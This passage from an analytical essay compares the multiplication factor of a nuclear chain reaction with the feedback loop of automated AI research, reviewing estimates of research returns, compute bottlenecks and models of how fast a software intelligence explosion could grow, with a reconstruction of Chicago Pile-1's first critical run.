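When k passes 1, λa passes β and the expression in round brackets passes smoothly through zero and changes sign, so nothing jumps. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5, and g is 0.3 a year. Three research programmes start with A growing at 3.75g, and then a rises just enough to put k at 0.99 in the first, 1 in the second and 1.01 in the third. Five years later, their growth rates are 8.9g, 9.2g and 9.6g. The first programme's growth rate will eventually level off at 150g, and the third's will reach infinity about 21 years after the start. For most of that time, an observer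 with ordinary data could not tell which programme had crossed the threshold.

The equation also explains why AI progress and neutrons differ in pace. In one generation, the neutron population of a pile changes by S − (1 − k)N. In a period of length 1/(βg_A), the growth rate of A, if it keeps changing at its current pace, changes by rg − (1 − k)g_A, which has the same form. A neutron generation takes about the same time however many neutrons there are, but the length of a research round, 1/(βg_A), depends on g_A. Rounds get longer as progress slows, so growth dies away gradually, and shorter as progress speeds up, so growth above the threshold is faster than any exponential. Whether research rounds could shorten without limit is a separate question, and the philosopher Toby Ord has worked on how the time between rounds would affect an explosion.

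All these results treat a as fixed at each step. The steady growth rates in the table apply only if a then stays constant long enough for growth to settle, which takes many years with the same numerical values. If a rose suddenly from 0.4 to 0.6, the growth rate would rise from 3.75g to only 4.3g after one year and 6.8g after five, before eventually settling at 15g. Anyone who mistook the one-year figure for the settled rate would estimate k at 0.65 when it was 0.9. Reactor operators can make the same error by reading a neutron counter too soon. The error is more serious for AI, because companies can automate a good deal of research in a few years and nobody makes them wait for growth to settle. The model also assumes that more AI labour can always make up for a shortage of people at the same rate. If some tasks still need a person, both a and k will fall as AI labour becomes plentiful.

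Other measures of feedback have the same threshold but give different values away from it. Cunningham and colleagues use the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A, summed over every path by which A affects its own improvement. In the model above, this elasticity is 1 − β + λa, which passes 1 when ra does. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.4 and a at 0.4, however, the elasticity is 0.84, while k is 0.6. Their calibration puts AI research below the threshold, but the result needs conversion before it can be compared with k.

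### Estimates of r

Estimating r requires data on how fast software improved in some field and how fast the research effort behind it grew. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the methods and applies them to several kinds of software. Its best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much playing strength each new version gains. The paper converts these gains into equivalent amounts of computing time and measures research effort by the number of tests the project ran on proposed changes. It estimates r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold, though the true value could plausibly be above it.

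For computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), linear programming and programs that solve logic problems, Erdil and colleagues had no such record, only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by the number of different authors who published in each field. They then used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and uses the data to narrow it. The central estimates were all above 1, but none significantly so. Epoch AI acknowledged that with only one data point per field, it also could not test whether the equation fitted. The institute gave most weight to chess and concluded that the results were not strong evidence for runaway growth from software alone.

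Eth and Davidson interpreted the same estimates more boldly. They gave the most weight to computer vision, with a central r of 1.4, because it resembles modern AI more closely than chess programs do. They argued that this figure omits two kinds of progress. One is improvement after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. The other is new abilities, rather than old ones achieved with less computing power, which might plausibly double it again. Their best guess was an r of roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. As a check, they compared the typical improvement in all kinds of computer algorithms, 28 per cent a year, with growth of about 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computing degrees. This gives an r of about 4, though they advised readers to treat it with particular caution.

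Both corrections seem to be in the right direction, but their size is mostly judgement. For the first, Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that improvements made after training add about as much each year as improvements in training. The upper end of their range depends on both doublings, and the computer vision data alone do not rule out an r below 1.

In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill added language models, the kind of AI system that companies now use for research. They counted papers on natural language processing and deep learning, and applied the same Bayesian method. Of the three fields they studied, language models had the highest central estimate and the only interval entirely above 1.

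| Field | Measure of research effort | Central r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (Erdil and colleagues) | tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.54 to 1.12 (95 per cent, from the standard error) |
| Computer vision (Erdil and colleagues) | authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (90 per cent) |
| Reinforcement learning (Erdil and colleagues) | authors of papers | 1.6 | |
| Linear programming (Erdil and colleagues) | authors of papers | 1.1 | |
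| Logic-problem solvers (Erdil and colleagues) | authors of papers | 3.5 | |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | papers | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90 per cent) |

Ho and Whitfill had limited confidence in the result for language models, because a count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. They therefore also measured effort by the growth of staff and computing power at OpenAI since late 2022. In continuously compounded terms, staff grew at about 0.85 a year, spending on computing power at 1.3 and algorithmic efficiency at 1.1. They gave computing power a weight of two-thirds in research effort, based on its share of the research budget. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, roughly half the estimate from papers. That may be too low, because OpenAI also benefits from research at universities, where staff and computing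 power have probably grown more slowly.

For the same technology, r can be above or below the threshold depending on what is counted as effort. The interval of 1.07 to 3.21 does not include this uncertainty, because it is based on using the number of papers as the measure of effort.

Ho and Whitfill also use the OpenAI figures to consider the case where experiments need computing power that AI labour cannot replace. They multiply r by the weight of labour in research, about one-third, which gives an expression of the same form as k = ra. All their central estimates then fall below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether experimental computing power is such a bottleneck.

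### A tenfold speed-up in about 17 months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most prominent use of these estimates. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They take Ho and Whitfill's central values for r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and ask how fast progress would speed up after full automation if r stayed at those values.

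Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so every doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. For progress to become ten times as fast, A must double about eight and a half times. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace of software progress, and round up to nine doublings. These would take about 17 months in total, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

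This calculation is cautious in that it starts from today's pace, because full automation would probably give a company far more research labour than it has now. Eth and Davidson suggested that the doubling time might fall to a month or two before the feedback had any effect.

The calculation also depends on numbers that the data hardly constrain. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas if researchers got in each other's way, it would be less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill called a λ above 1 unrealistic. They said the data cannot be used to estimate λ and β separately, but hoped that their ratio, r, would still be about right. But r determines only whether progress accelerates. How fast it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β, which can change a great deal while r stays the same. If λ is 1 and β falls in proportion, the same calculation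 gives about 23 months. If λ is 0.7, which means that researchers do get in each other's way, it gives about 32 months. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat the diminishing returns to parallel labour as a separate parameter from r, which seems the better practice.

The other strong assumption is that r stays constant. Eight and a half doublings multiply A by about 360, so the 17-month estimate depends on ideas getting harder to find at the same rate throughout a 360-fold improvement. With λ at 0.7, that rate would have to hold through an improvement of more than 100,000-fold. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits, and that nobody knows how far off those limits are. If r fell below 1 early enough, the acceleration would end before progress became ten times as fast.

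Chan and colleagues also list reasons why r may be wrong. The step from A to research effort is exact only if A measures the computing power needed to run an AI system, because that determines how many copies fit on the same chips. The existing estimates instead measure the computing power needed to train one. Better training makes systems more capable rather than more numerous, so they had to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion. They call this assumption potentially questionable. It could also underestimate the gain, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

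Growth in computing power over the years in the data biases the estimates in the opposite direction. Some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from larger computers, in which case r would be lower once computing power stopped growing. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but only small gains in small runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes the same criticism of earlier analyses. But it adds that some of them also used figures for software progress that were too low, and that correcting this makes an explosion look more likely.

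Economists have tested the research equation on industries that grow by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues warn that it may not hold for the much faster growth of an intelligence explosion, and that it certainly fails in the extreme case, where it implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress in a finite time. In reality, people or machines must solve some research problems in sequence, and chips can only run so fast.

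## Whether one number can describe the returns to AI research

A single multiplication factor can describe a chain reaction because neutrons can be treated as interchangeable and the pile hardly changes while they multiply. Neutrons differ in speed and position, but the mixture soon settles, and one average then describes every generation. The pile also uses its fuel very slowly. At 200 watts, Chicago Pile-1 would have taken more than a year to use up a millionth of its fissile uranium.

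AI research has neither property. Some discoveries matter far more than others, and each one changes what the next is worth. Yet the research equation treats r as a constant and A as a single quantity that means the same thing on any hardware and for any purpose. There are several reasons to doubt both assumptions. In some of the cases below, the research loop starts above the threshold and then falls below it without losing any people or chips.

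### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as thought. If AI systems supplied almost unlimited thought but the stock of chips stayed the same, progress would depend on how well thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a cost-minimizing company uses about σ per cent more of it per worker. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, the company needs them in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers.

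Whitfill and Wu worked out when growth would run away once AI can do all the work of human researchers. If σ is above 1, growth runs away whenever r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, growth runs away only if r multiplied by the weight of labour in research exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, growth can run away only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances, and then a constant number of human researchers could have caused runaway growth without AI.

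Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became far cheaper relative to labour, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. This implies that the two inputs are substitutes, with a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). But frontier models were also growing, and researchers may learn little about a huge model from an experiment on a tiny one. Their second version therefore replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet spending still shifted towards experiments, which implies that experiments and labour are complements, with a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

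The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power companies used for research, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio that the news outlet The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. The size of this ratio doesn't affect σ, but any change in it over the decade would. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, whose effect the second version is meant to estimate. The first answer is less certain than its standard error suggests, because σ fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power another way.

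Eth and Davidson replied to the general worry by arguing that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as for final training runs, so a fixed stock of chips would support more and more experiments. That is right if experiments stay the same size. In Whitfill and Wu's second version they don't, because the same algorithms also make the frontier model more advanced, and the number of experiments the chips can support near the frontier does not change. The reply then also depends on the premise that AI researchers would be better than people at predicting from small models how large ones will behave.

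Even if the inputs are complements, progress can speed up for a while. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that, under a standard formula with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. This ceiling is very sensitive to σ. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, progress can become at most 2 times as fast when σ is 0.5, 32 times when σ is 0.83 and 512 times when σ is 0.9.

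The same formula shows how the loop gain would fall. Suppose AI does all the labour, λ is 1 and β is 0.4, so that r is 2.5. At the start, 1 per cent more labour adds half a per cent to research effort, which makes the loop gain 1.25. As AI labour grows while the number of chips stays fixed, each further 1 per cent of labour adds less. By the time software is 7.6 times as good, the loop gain has fallen to 1. Progress peaks at that point, only 11 per cent faster than at the start, and then slows. Someone who measured the loop gain at the start and assumed it would stay at 1.25 would have predicted singular growth.

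One objection to formulas of this kind is that the ratio of computing power to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. This is evidence against a low σ for computing power as a whole. It is weaker evidence against the version that uses near-frontier experiments, because their number has probably changed much less.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) concluded that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that direct experiments are the best way to improve on them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which a company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Since this is expensive, they suggest varying only the amount of AI labour, or asking research managers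 how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. If doubling the staff would help almost as much as doubling both, chips are not yet the bottleneck. The answers would hold only near present conditions, though, and doubling the staff is a small change compared with what full automation might bring.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, questioned the measure of algorithmic efficiency, which Whitfill and Wu took for granted when they questioned the inputs. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and compared how much computing power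 each needed to reach the same accuracy.

Most of the inventions were minor, and few even doubled efficiency. Multiplied together, their individual gains come to a factor of 21.7, but the inventions combined raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.9. The transformer was the exception. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design for processing text, at an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as efficient at a harder one that took more computing power to reach. Its advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run. A later change in how developers divide computing power between larger models and more data also helps mainly in large runs.

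These results give a total gain of 3,360 times when extended to the training runs of 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a very small run, the gain over the whole period may be only about 20 times. The 2023 figures are a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and used a tiny fraction of a frontier model's computing power. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported than any particular multiple.

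It also means that the growth of A depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same design every year with more computing power. The design is a mixture of experts, a transformer that uses only part of its network at a time, and it is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every scale. The company's algorithms improve by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, although nobody has invented anything. Since r depends on the growth of A, the choice of baseline alone could change r from a substantial number to zero.

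For a research loop on a fixed stock of chips, the danger is that better algorithms would stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which AI capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training computing power T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100 and A is 10, capability is 1,000. Raising A to 100 raises capability to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing because the algorithms are then too advanced for the hardware. Capability stays at T² until someone buys more chips. A 1 per cent gain in A therefore raises capability by 1 per cent until A equals T, after which the loop gain is zero.

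Cunningham and colleagues reply to their own example by suggesting that companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were making their runs larger every year. Researchers whose computing power did not grow would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories do now. This is plausible, but there is little evidence on how fast such a search would go. Gundlach and colleagues add that an invention like the transformer may look unremarkable in small runs, so a laboratory that is short of chips could discard it.

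### Growth spurts

AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose building a model involves two processes, and the computing costs of the two add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the processes, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Cunningham and colleagues use this formula for a case in which AI helps to improve A2 but not A1. The table shows an example with invented numbers. The AI-assisted process accounts for 90 per cent of the cost at first, AI does all the research on it, with λ = 1 and β = 0.4, and nobody improves the other process.

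| Efficiency of the assisted process, as a multiple of its start | Overall efficiency | Assisted process's share of the remaining cost | Growth rate of overall efficiency (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 90 per cent | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 82 per cent | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 69 per cent | 1.36 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 53 per cent | 1.20 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 36 per cent | 0.84 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 22 per cent | 0.48 |

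Progress speeds up by about a third and then stalls, because the assisted process now uses so few resources that further reductions make little difference. Overall efficiency can never pass 10, however good the assisted process gets. The first three rows alone would give an observer good reason to think that an explosion had begun.

AI could prevent the stall if it also began to help with the neglected process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as when researchers make a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as with new model designs. New designs such as the transformer have brought the largest gains of the past decade. If that pattern continues, the largest gains will keep coming from the work that AI is expected to help least. Data on which kinds of algorithm AI is improving would therefore be more useful than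 a single figure for the speed-up.

### Narrow research skill and broad ability

In a pile, the same fissions sustain the reaction and release the heat, but the skills that sustain the AI research loop may differ from those that are useful in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a narrow capability, useful for improving algorithms, from a broad one, useful in the economy. Only the narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so the loop gain can pass 1 while the broad capability grows at an ordinary pace or even slows down.

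The growth rate of broad ability is the growth rate of A multiplied by the elasticity of broad ability with respect to A. Suppose that each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by 20 per cent but the elasticity falls by 30 per cent. Algorithms then improve faster and faster, while the growth rate of broad ability falls by 16 per cent with each doubling. The elasticity might fall because practical skills depend on data that a laboratory can't produce by itself, whereas computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems.

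Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division is not clean. A system that excels at improving algorithms would probably also be good at mathematics, programming and other economically valuable work with answers that are easy to check. It might also discover a method that lets AI learn from far less data, which would remove the obstacle to broad ability. So far this is an argument about what could happen, with no estimate of how quickly the elasticity would fall. It is still a reason not to judge the state of the research loop from the economy alone, or to predict the economy's future from the research loop.

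### Efficiency and capability as separate routes

A company can get more research out of its AI systems if they learn to do tasks that only people could do before, or if each chip does more of the tasks they can already do. The research equation merges these two effects, as if enough mediocre researchers could always replace one genius. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats the two effects separately.

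In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The number of human researchers and the computing power that runs AI researchers are fixed. Capability means the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency means how much of an automated task one unit of computing power can do. As A rises, efficiency increases and the share of tasks only people can do shrinks, each at a constant elasticity.

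If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research output. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output could rise to at most (1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ)) times what the people would produce alone. At Tadepalli's central σ of 0.61, this limit is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do nine-tenths. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks, and research output cannot exceed the fixed total of human and AI labour.

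An explosion in this model requires two numbers to be above 1. If η is the elasticity of efficiency with respect to A, and μ is the elasticity with which the human-only share shrinks, these are

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

In the long run, whether progress speeds up depends on the smaller of the two effects. The model therefore still reduces to one number, but averaging the two effects would not give that number.

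Tadepalli then estimated both from recent data. Efficiency has grown at a continuously compounded rate of about 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Tadepalli had no list of AI research tasks to count for capability, so he used the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. From this and data on how long tasks take, Tadepalli inferred that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from growing computing power, he estimated capability returns of 3.45.

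To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56 per cent of the draws, capability returns in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the draws, which makes efficiency the more likely bottleneck.

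Both estimates rest on little evidence. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four published rates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest, from Gundlach and colleagues, counts only the gains that do not depend on scale. Using that rate alone would give efficiency returns of about 0.1, while using only the highest would give about 1.4. The capability figure depends on how common very long tasks are, which Tadepalli estimated from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. Basing that estimate on every task longer than one hour lowers capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4.

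The model also leaves out experiments, so it cannot settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised. In the model, AI never takes over the last human tasks, so it is unsuitable for a world in which research is fully automated. And if an AI had far better judgement than any person about which research to pursue, the model would represent it only as an efficient AI.

### Changing the scale of measurement

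AI capability has no natural unit comparable to a count of neutrons. If a system scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some measure in successive years, its progress is exponential. The base-2 logarithms of these scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so on that scale the same progress is linear. Nothing about the systems determines which scale is better. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computing power. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the index instead.

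Changing the scale on which capability is measured does not affect the loop gain, because capability is only an intermediate step in the loop and its units cancel out. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in A raises a capability score by 6 per cent, and each 1 per cent on the score raises research effort by 0.1 per cent. The gain in A then raises research effort by 0.6 per cent. Replacing the score with its square doubles the first effect to 12 per cent and halves the second to 0.05 per cent, so research effort still rises by 0.6 per cent.

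Changing the scale used to measure A doesn't change the date of the singularity either, in models that have one. If A reaches infinity on a certain day, so does its logarithm. The exception is a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of tasks a system can do.

The shape of a capability curve depends on how capability is measured, so "capability is growing exponentially" and "capability growth is slowing down" can both be true of the same systems. The claim that broad ability might fail to accelerate has the same problem, which Cunningham and colleagues address by suggesting economic value as the unit. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, depends on the baseline, so A also needs a stated reference design and scale, even though it seems safer as a ratio between two amounts of computing power.

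### A loop gain for current conditions

To find out whether the loop is above the threshold today, forecasters need only the present loop gain, with people, chips and data held fixed, rather than a universal constant. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it may be possible to measure how research responds to better AI without knowing the full formula for how people, machines and experiments produce discoveries. A company could vary one input slightly and observe the result.

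Such a measurement would show whether progress is speeding itself up, but not how long that will last. In the example with fixed chips, the loop gain fell to 1 after a 7.6-fold improvement in software. At the threefold yearly improvement that Cunningham and colleagues use in their calibration, that would take less than two years. Fermi's crew remeasured their pile each day because they had added more bricks, but an AI company would have to remeasure even if it had added no people or chips, because the better software would itself have changed the gain.

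## Generation time and the speed of growth above the threshold

A loop gain above 1 means that each round of research brings a larger gain than the last. How soon those gains arrive depends on how long a round takes. Similarly, the reaction in a pile grows when k is above 1, at a rate that depends on the generation time.

### The growth formula

The generation time, ℓ, is the average time between one fission and the fissions that its neutrons cause. In each generation the neutron population N changes by (k − 1)N, so it changes at a rate of (k − 1)N/ℓ. If k stays constant and the outside source is too weak to matter, the population after a time t is

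N(t) = N0 exp((k − 1)t/ℓ)

Here N0 is the starting population and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The population grows by a factor of e in a time ℓ/(k − 1), and doubles in about 69% of that time. Halving the generation time ℓ therefore speeds up growth as much as doubling k − 1.

Generation times differ enormously between devices. In a graphite pile, most neutrons take roughly a thousandth of a second to cause another fission, because they first slow down by bouncing off carbon nuclei. In a bomb they don't slow down, and a generation takes about a hundred-millionth of a second. With k at 1.001 and no other delays, the number of neutrons would double in 0.7 seconds in the pile and in 7 millionths of a second in the bomb.

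### Delayed neutrons and prompt criticality

By this formula, Chicago Pile-1 should have been impossible to control. With k at 1.0006 and a generation time of a thousandth of a second, its activity would have doubled every 1.2 seconds and grown by a factor of about four quadrillion in a minute.

The crew was saved by the small minority of neutrons that are released late. About 99.35 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235, the isotope that does most of the fissioning, are prompt neutrons, released at the moment of fission. The other 0.65 per cent are delayed neutrons, which come from radioactive fragments of the split nucleus about 13 seconds later on average. Averaged over all neutrons, this delay adds about 0.085 seconds to the generation time, bringing it to nearly 0.1 second. With ℓ at 0.1 second and k at 1.0006, the doubling time is about two minutes.

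The few delayed neutrons can slow the whole reaction because the prompt neutrons cannot sustain it alone. When k is 1.0006, the prompt neutrons from one fission cause only 0.994 new fissions on average, so a chain of prompt fissions dies out. Each delayed neutron starts a burst of about 170 fissions, by the subcritical multiplication formula 1/(1 − k) with k = 0.994, and the burst is over within about a second. The reaction can then grow only as more delayed neutrons appear.

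When k reaches about 1.0065, growth no longer has to wait for the delayed neutrons, because the prompt neutrons alone cause one new fission per fission. The pile is then called prompt critical. The doubling times below come from standard data on uranium-235, whose delayed neutrons fall into six groups with different delays.

| k | Doubling time | Doubling time if every neutron were prompt |
|---|---|---|
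| 1.0006 | 77 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 1.003 | 5.5 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 1.0065 | 0.6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 1.01 | 0.2 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

The growth rate rises very steeply as k approaches prompt criticality, but it does not jump there. Between the first row and the third, the excess of k over 1 grows elevenfold and the doubling time shrinks by a factor of well over 100. The average generation time of 0.1 second gives a fair estimate of the doubling time only when k is very close to 1. At k = 1.003, it gives 23 seconds, which is four times too long.

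The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes the 0.65 per cent margin as the difference between a useful reactor and one that explodes. Power in a graphite pile just past that margin would rise faster than its crew could react, but the reaction would still grow tens of millions of times more slowly than in a bomb. What happened next would depend on how heating affected the reaction.

### The run of 2 December 1942

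The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) reconstructs the day from interviews with witnesses and the chart of the neutron count. At 10:37 a.m. Fermi had the physicist George Weil pull the last control rod out until 13 feet remained in the pile. The count rose and levelled off, and did so again when Weil withdrew the rod another foot and then another six inches. Shortly after 11:35 an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because someone had set its trip point too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

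In the afternoon Weil pulled the rod out by another foot, then six inches, then a foot more. Fermi told his colleague Arthur Compton that this time the trace would "climb and continue to climb." For the next few minutes he repeatedly calculated the rate of rise on a slide rule. Activity also rises in a subcritical pile after a withdrawal, but its percentage growth rate falls as the activity levels off. Fermi was looking for the constant rate that the formula gives when k is above 1. When he found it, he announced that the curve was exponential.

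The emergency arrangements depended on human reaction times. Norman Hilberry stood ready with an axe to cut a rope that held back a weighted safety rod, and three men waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it. These precautions were sensible because the pile's activity took minutes to double. If it had doubled every 1.2 seconds, the pile would have become 18 times as active in the five seconds it might take to swing the axe.

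According to the supplement, the activity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes and rose about 16,000-fold. The older records support the rough rate of growth but not the 16,000-fold total. Fermi wrote that with all the cadmium out, the activity doubled about every minute and the "relaxation time" was about two minutes. That term normally means the time to grow by a factor of e, which would make the doubling time 83 seconds, close to the 77 seconds in the table. The US government's official account of the bomb project instead defines the relaxation time as the time to double, which may be the source of the supplement's two minutes.

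The 28-minute figure counts from 3:25 to 3:53, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* repeats it. But a footnote in the 1982 history gives 3:36 as the accepted official time of the last withdrawal, which shortens the interval to 17 minutes.

The power readings also count against a 16,000-fold rise. The run ended at about half a watt, so the pile would have had to start at 0.00003 watts, roughly its level when it was 25 layers high. It was already producing about 0.003 watts when it was two layers short of critical, and it was probably at least that active before the last withdrawal. The rise was therefore more likely less than 200-fold. That is seven or eight doublings, each lasting a little over two minutes if the whole rise took 17 minutes. The last rod may not have been fully out, in which case k was below 1.0006 that afternoon.

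### Trips round the research loop

In the standard research equation, an improvement in AI raises research effort the moment it exists. In practice, each improvement has to go through design, training and testing before it can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) works out the effect of this delay and compares the research loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short for most listeners to notice, but in AI research each step may last months or years.

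Ord uses continuous equations in which A improves at a rate proportional to A^p. For fully automated research in the standard model, p is 1 + λ − β, so it exceeds 1 whenever r does. In these equations, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on using a power of A. If the rate is A log A instead, growth outruns every exponential but never becomes infinite. This could happen if A stood for the number of AI researchers and each one contributed in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because of weak spillovers from others' work. Such cases occupy a narrow zone between exponential and singular growth in continuous equations, and Ord says they would be little more than a footnote if research were continuous.

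When research proceeds in separate trips round the loop, the narrow zone becomes very wide. Suppose each trip takes three months, A starts at 1, and each trip adds A² to it. If the same growth were continuous, A would reach infinity in three months. With separate trips, A grows as follows.

| Trip | A at the end | Generation time | Average doubling time during the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 91 days | 91 days |
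| 2 | 6 | 91 days | 57 days |
| 3 | 42 | 91 days | 32 days |
| 4 | 1,806 | 91 days | 17 days |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 91 days | 8 days |

In 15 months A grows by a factor of more than three million, and its growth is faster than any exponential. A still stays finite, because only finitely many trips fit into any finite period and each one adds a finite amount. The same holds if trips get shorter, as long as they never fall below some minimum length.

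The last two columns show why Ord distinguishes generation time from doubling time. The doubling time is the length of a trip around the loop divided by the number of doublings it brings, so a one-second trip that doubles A has the same doubling time as a two-second trip that quadruples it. If each trip brings more doublings than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the trips stay the same length. A short doubling time is therefore no evidence that the loop has become quick.

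### Ord's condition for singular growth

Ord then lets the trips vary in length. Let T_n be the duration of the nth trip and ΔA_n the amount it adds to A. By his theorem, A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the durations T_n have a finite sum and the gains ΔA_n have an infinite sum.

The proof has three cases. If the durations have no finite total, only finitely many trips finish before any given date, so A is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed level however many trips there are. If the durations have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many trips finish by some date, and A passes every level before then.

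In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a toy model that meets both conditions. Computer speed was then doubling about every two years, and Solomonoff imagined AI systems doing the work behind each doubling. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in half the time. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years (2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4). The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed-up need not be exponential. Speed still becomes infinite in a finite time if machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, but not if they are only n times as fast.

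Ord doubts that any real loop could keep shortening like this. Faster chips have needed ever more researchers and money, and factories need time to make each new generation. If no doubling in Solomonoff's model can take less than a month, the first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast. Over the next year their speed grows more than 4,000-fold, so growth would still be very hard to keep up with.

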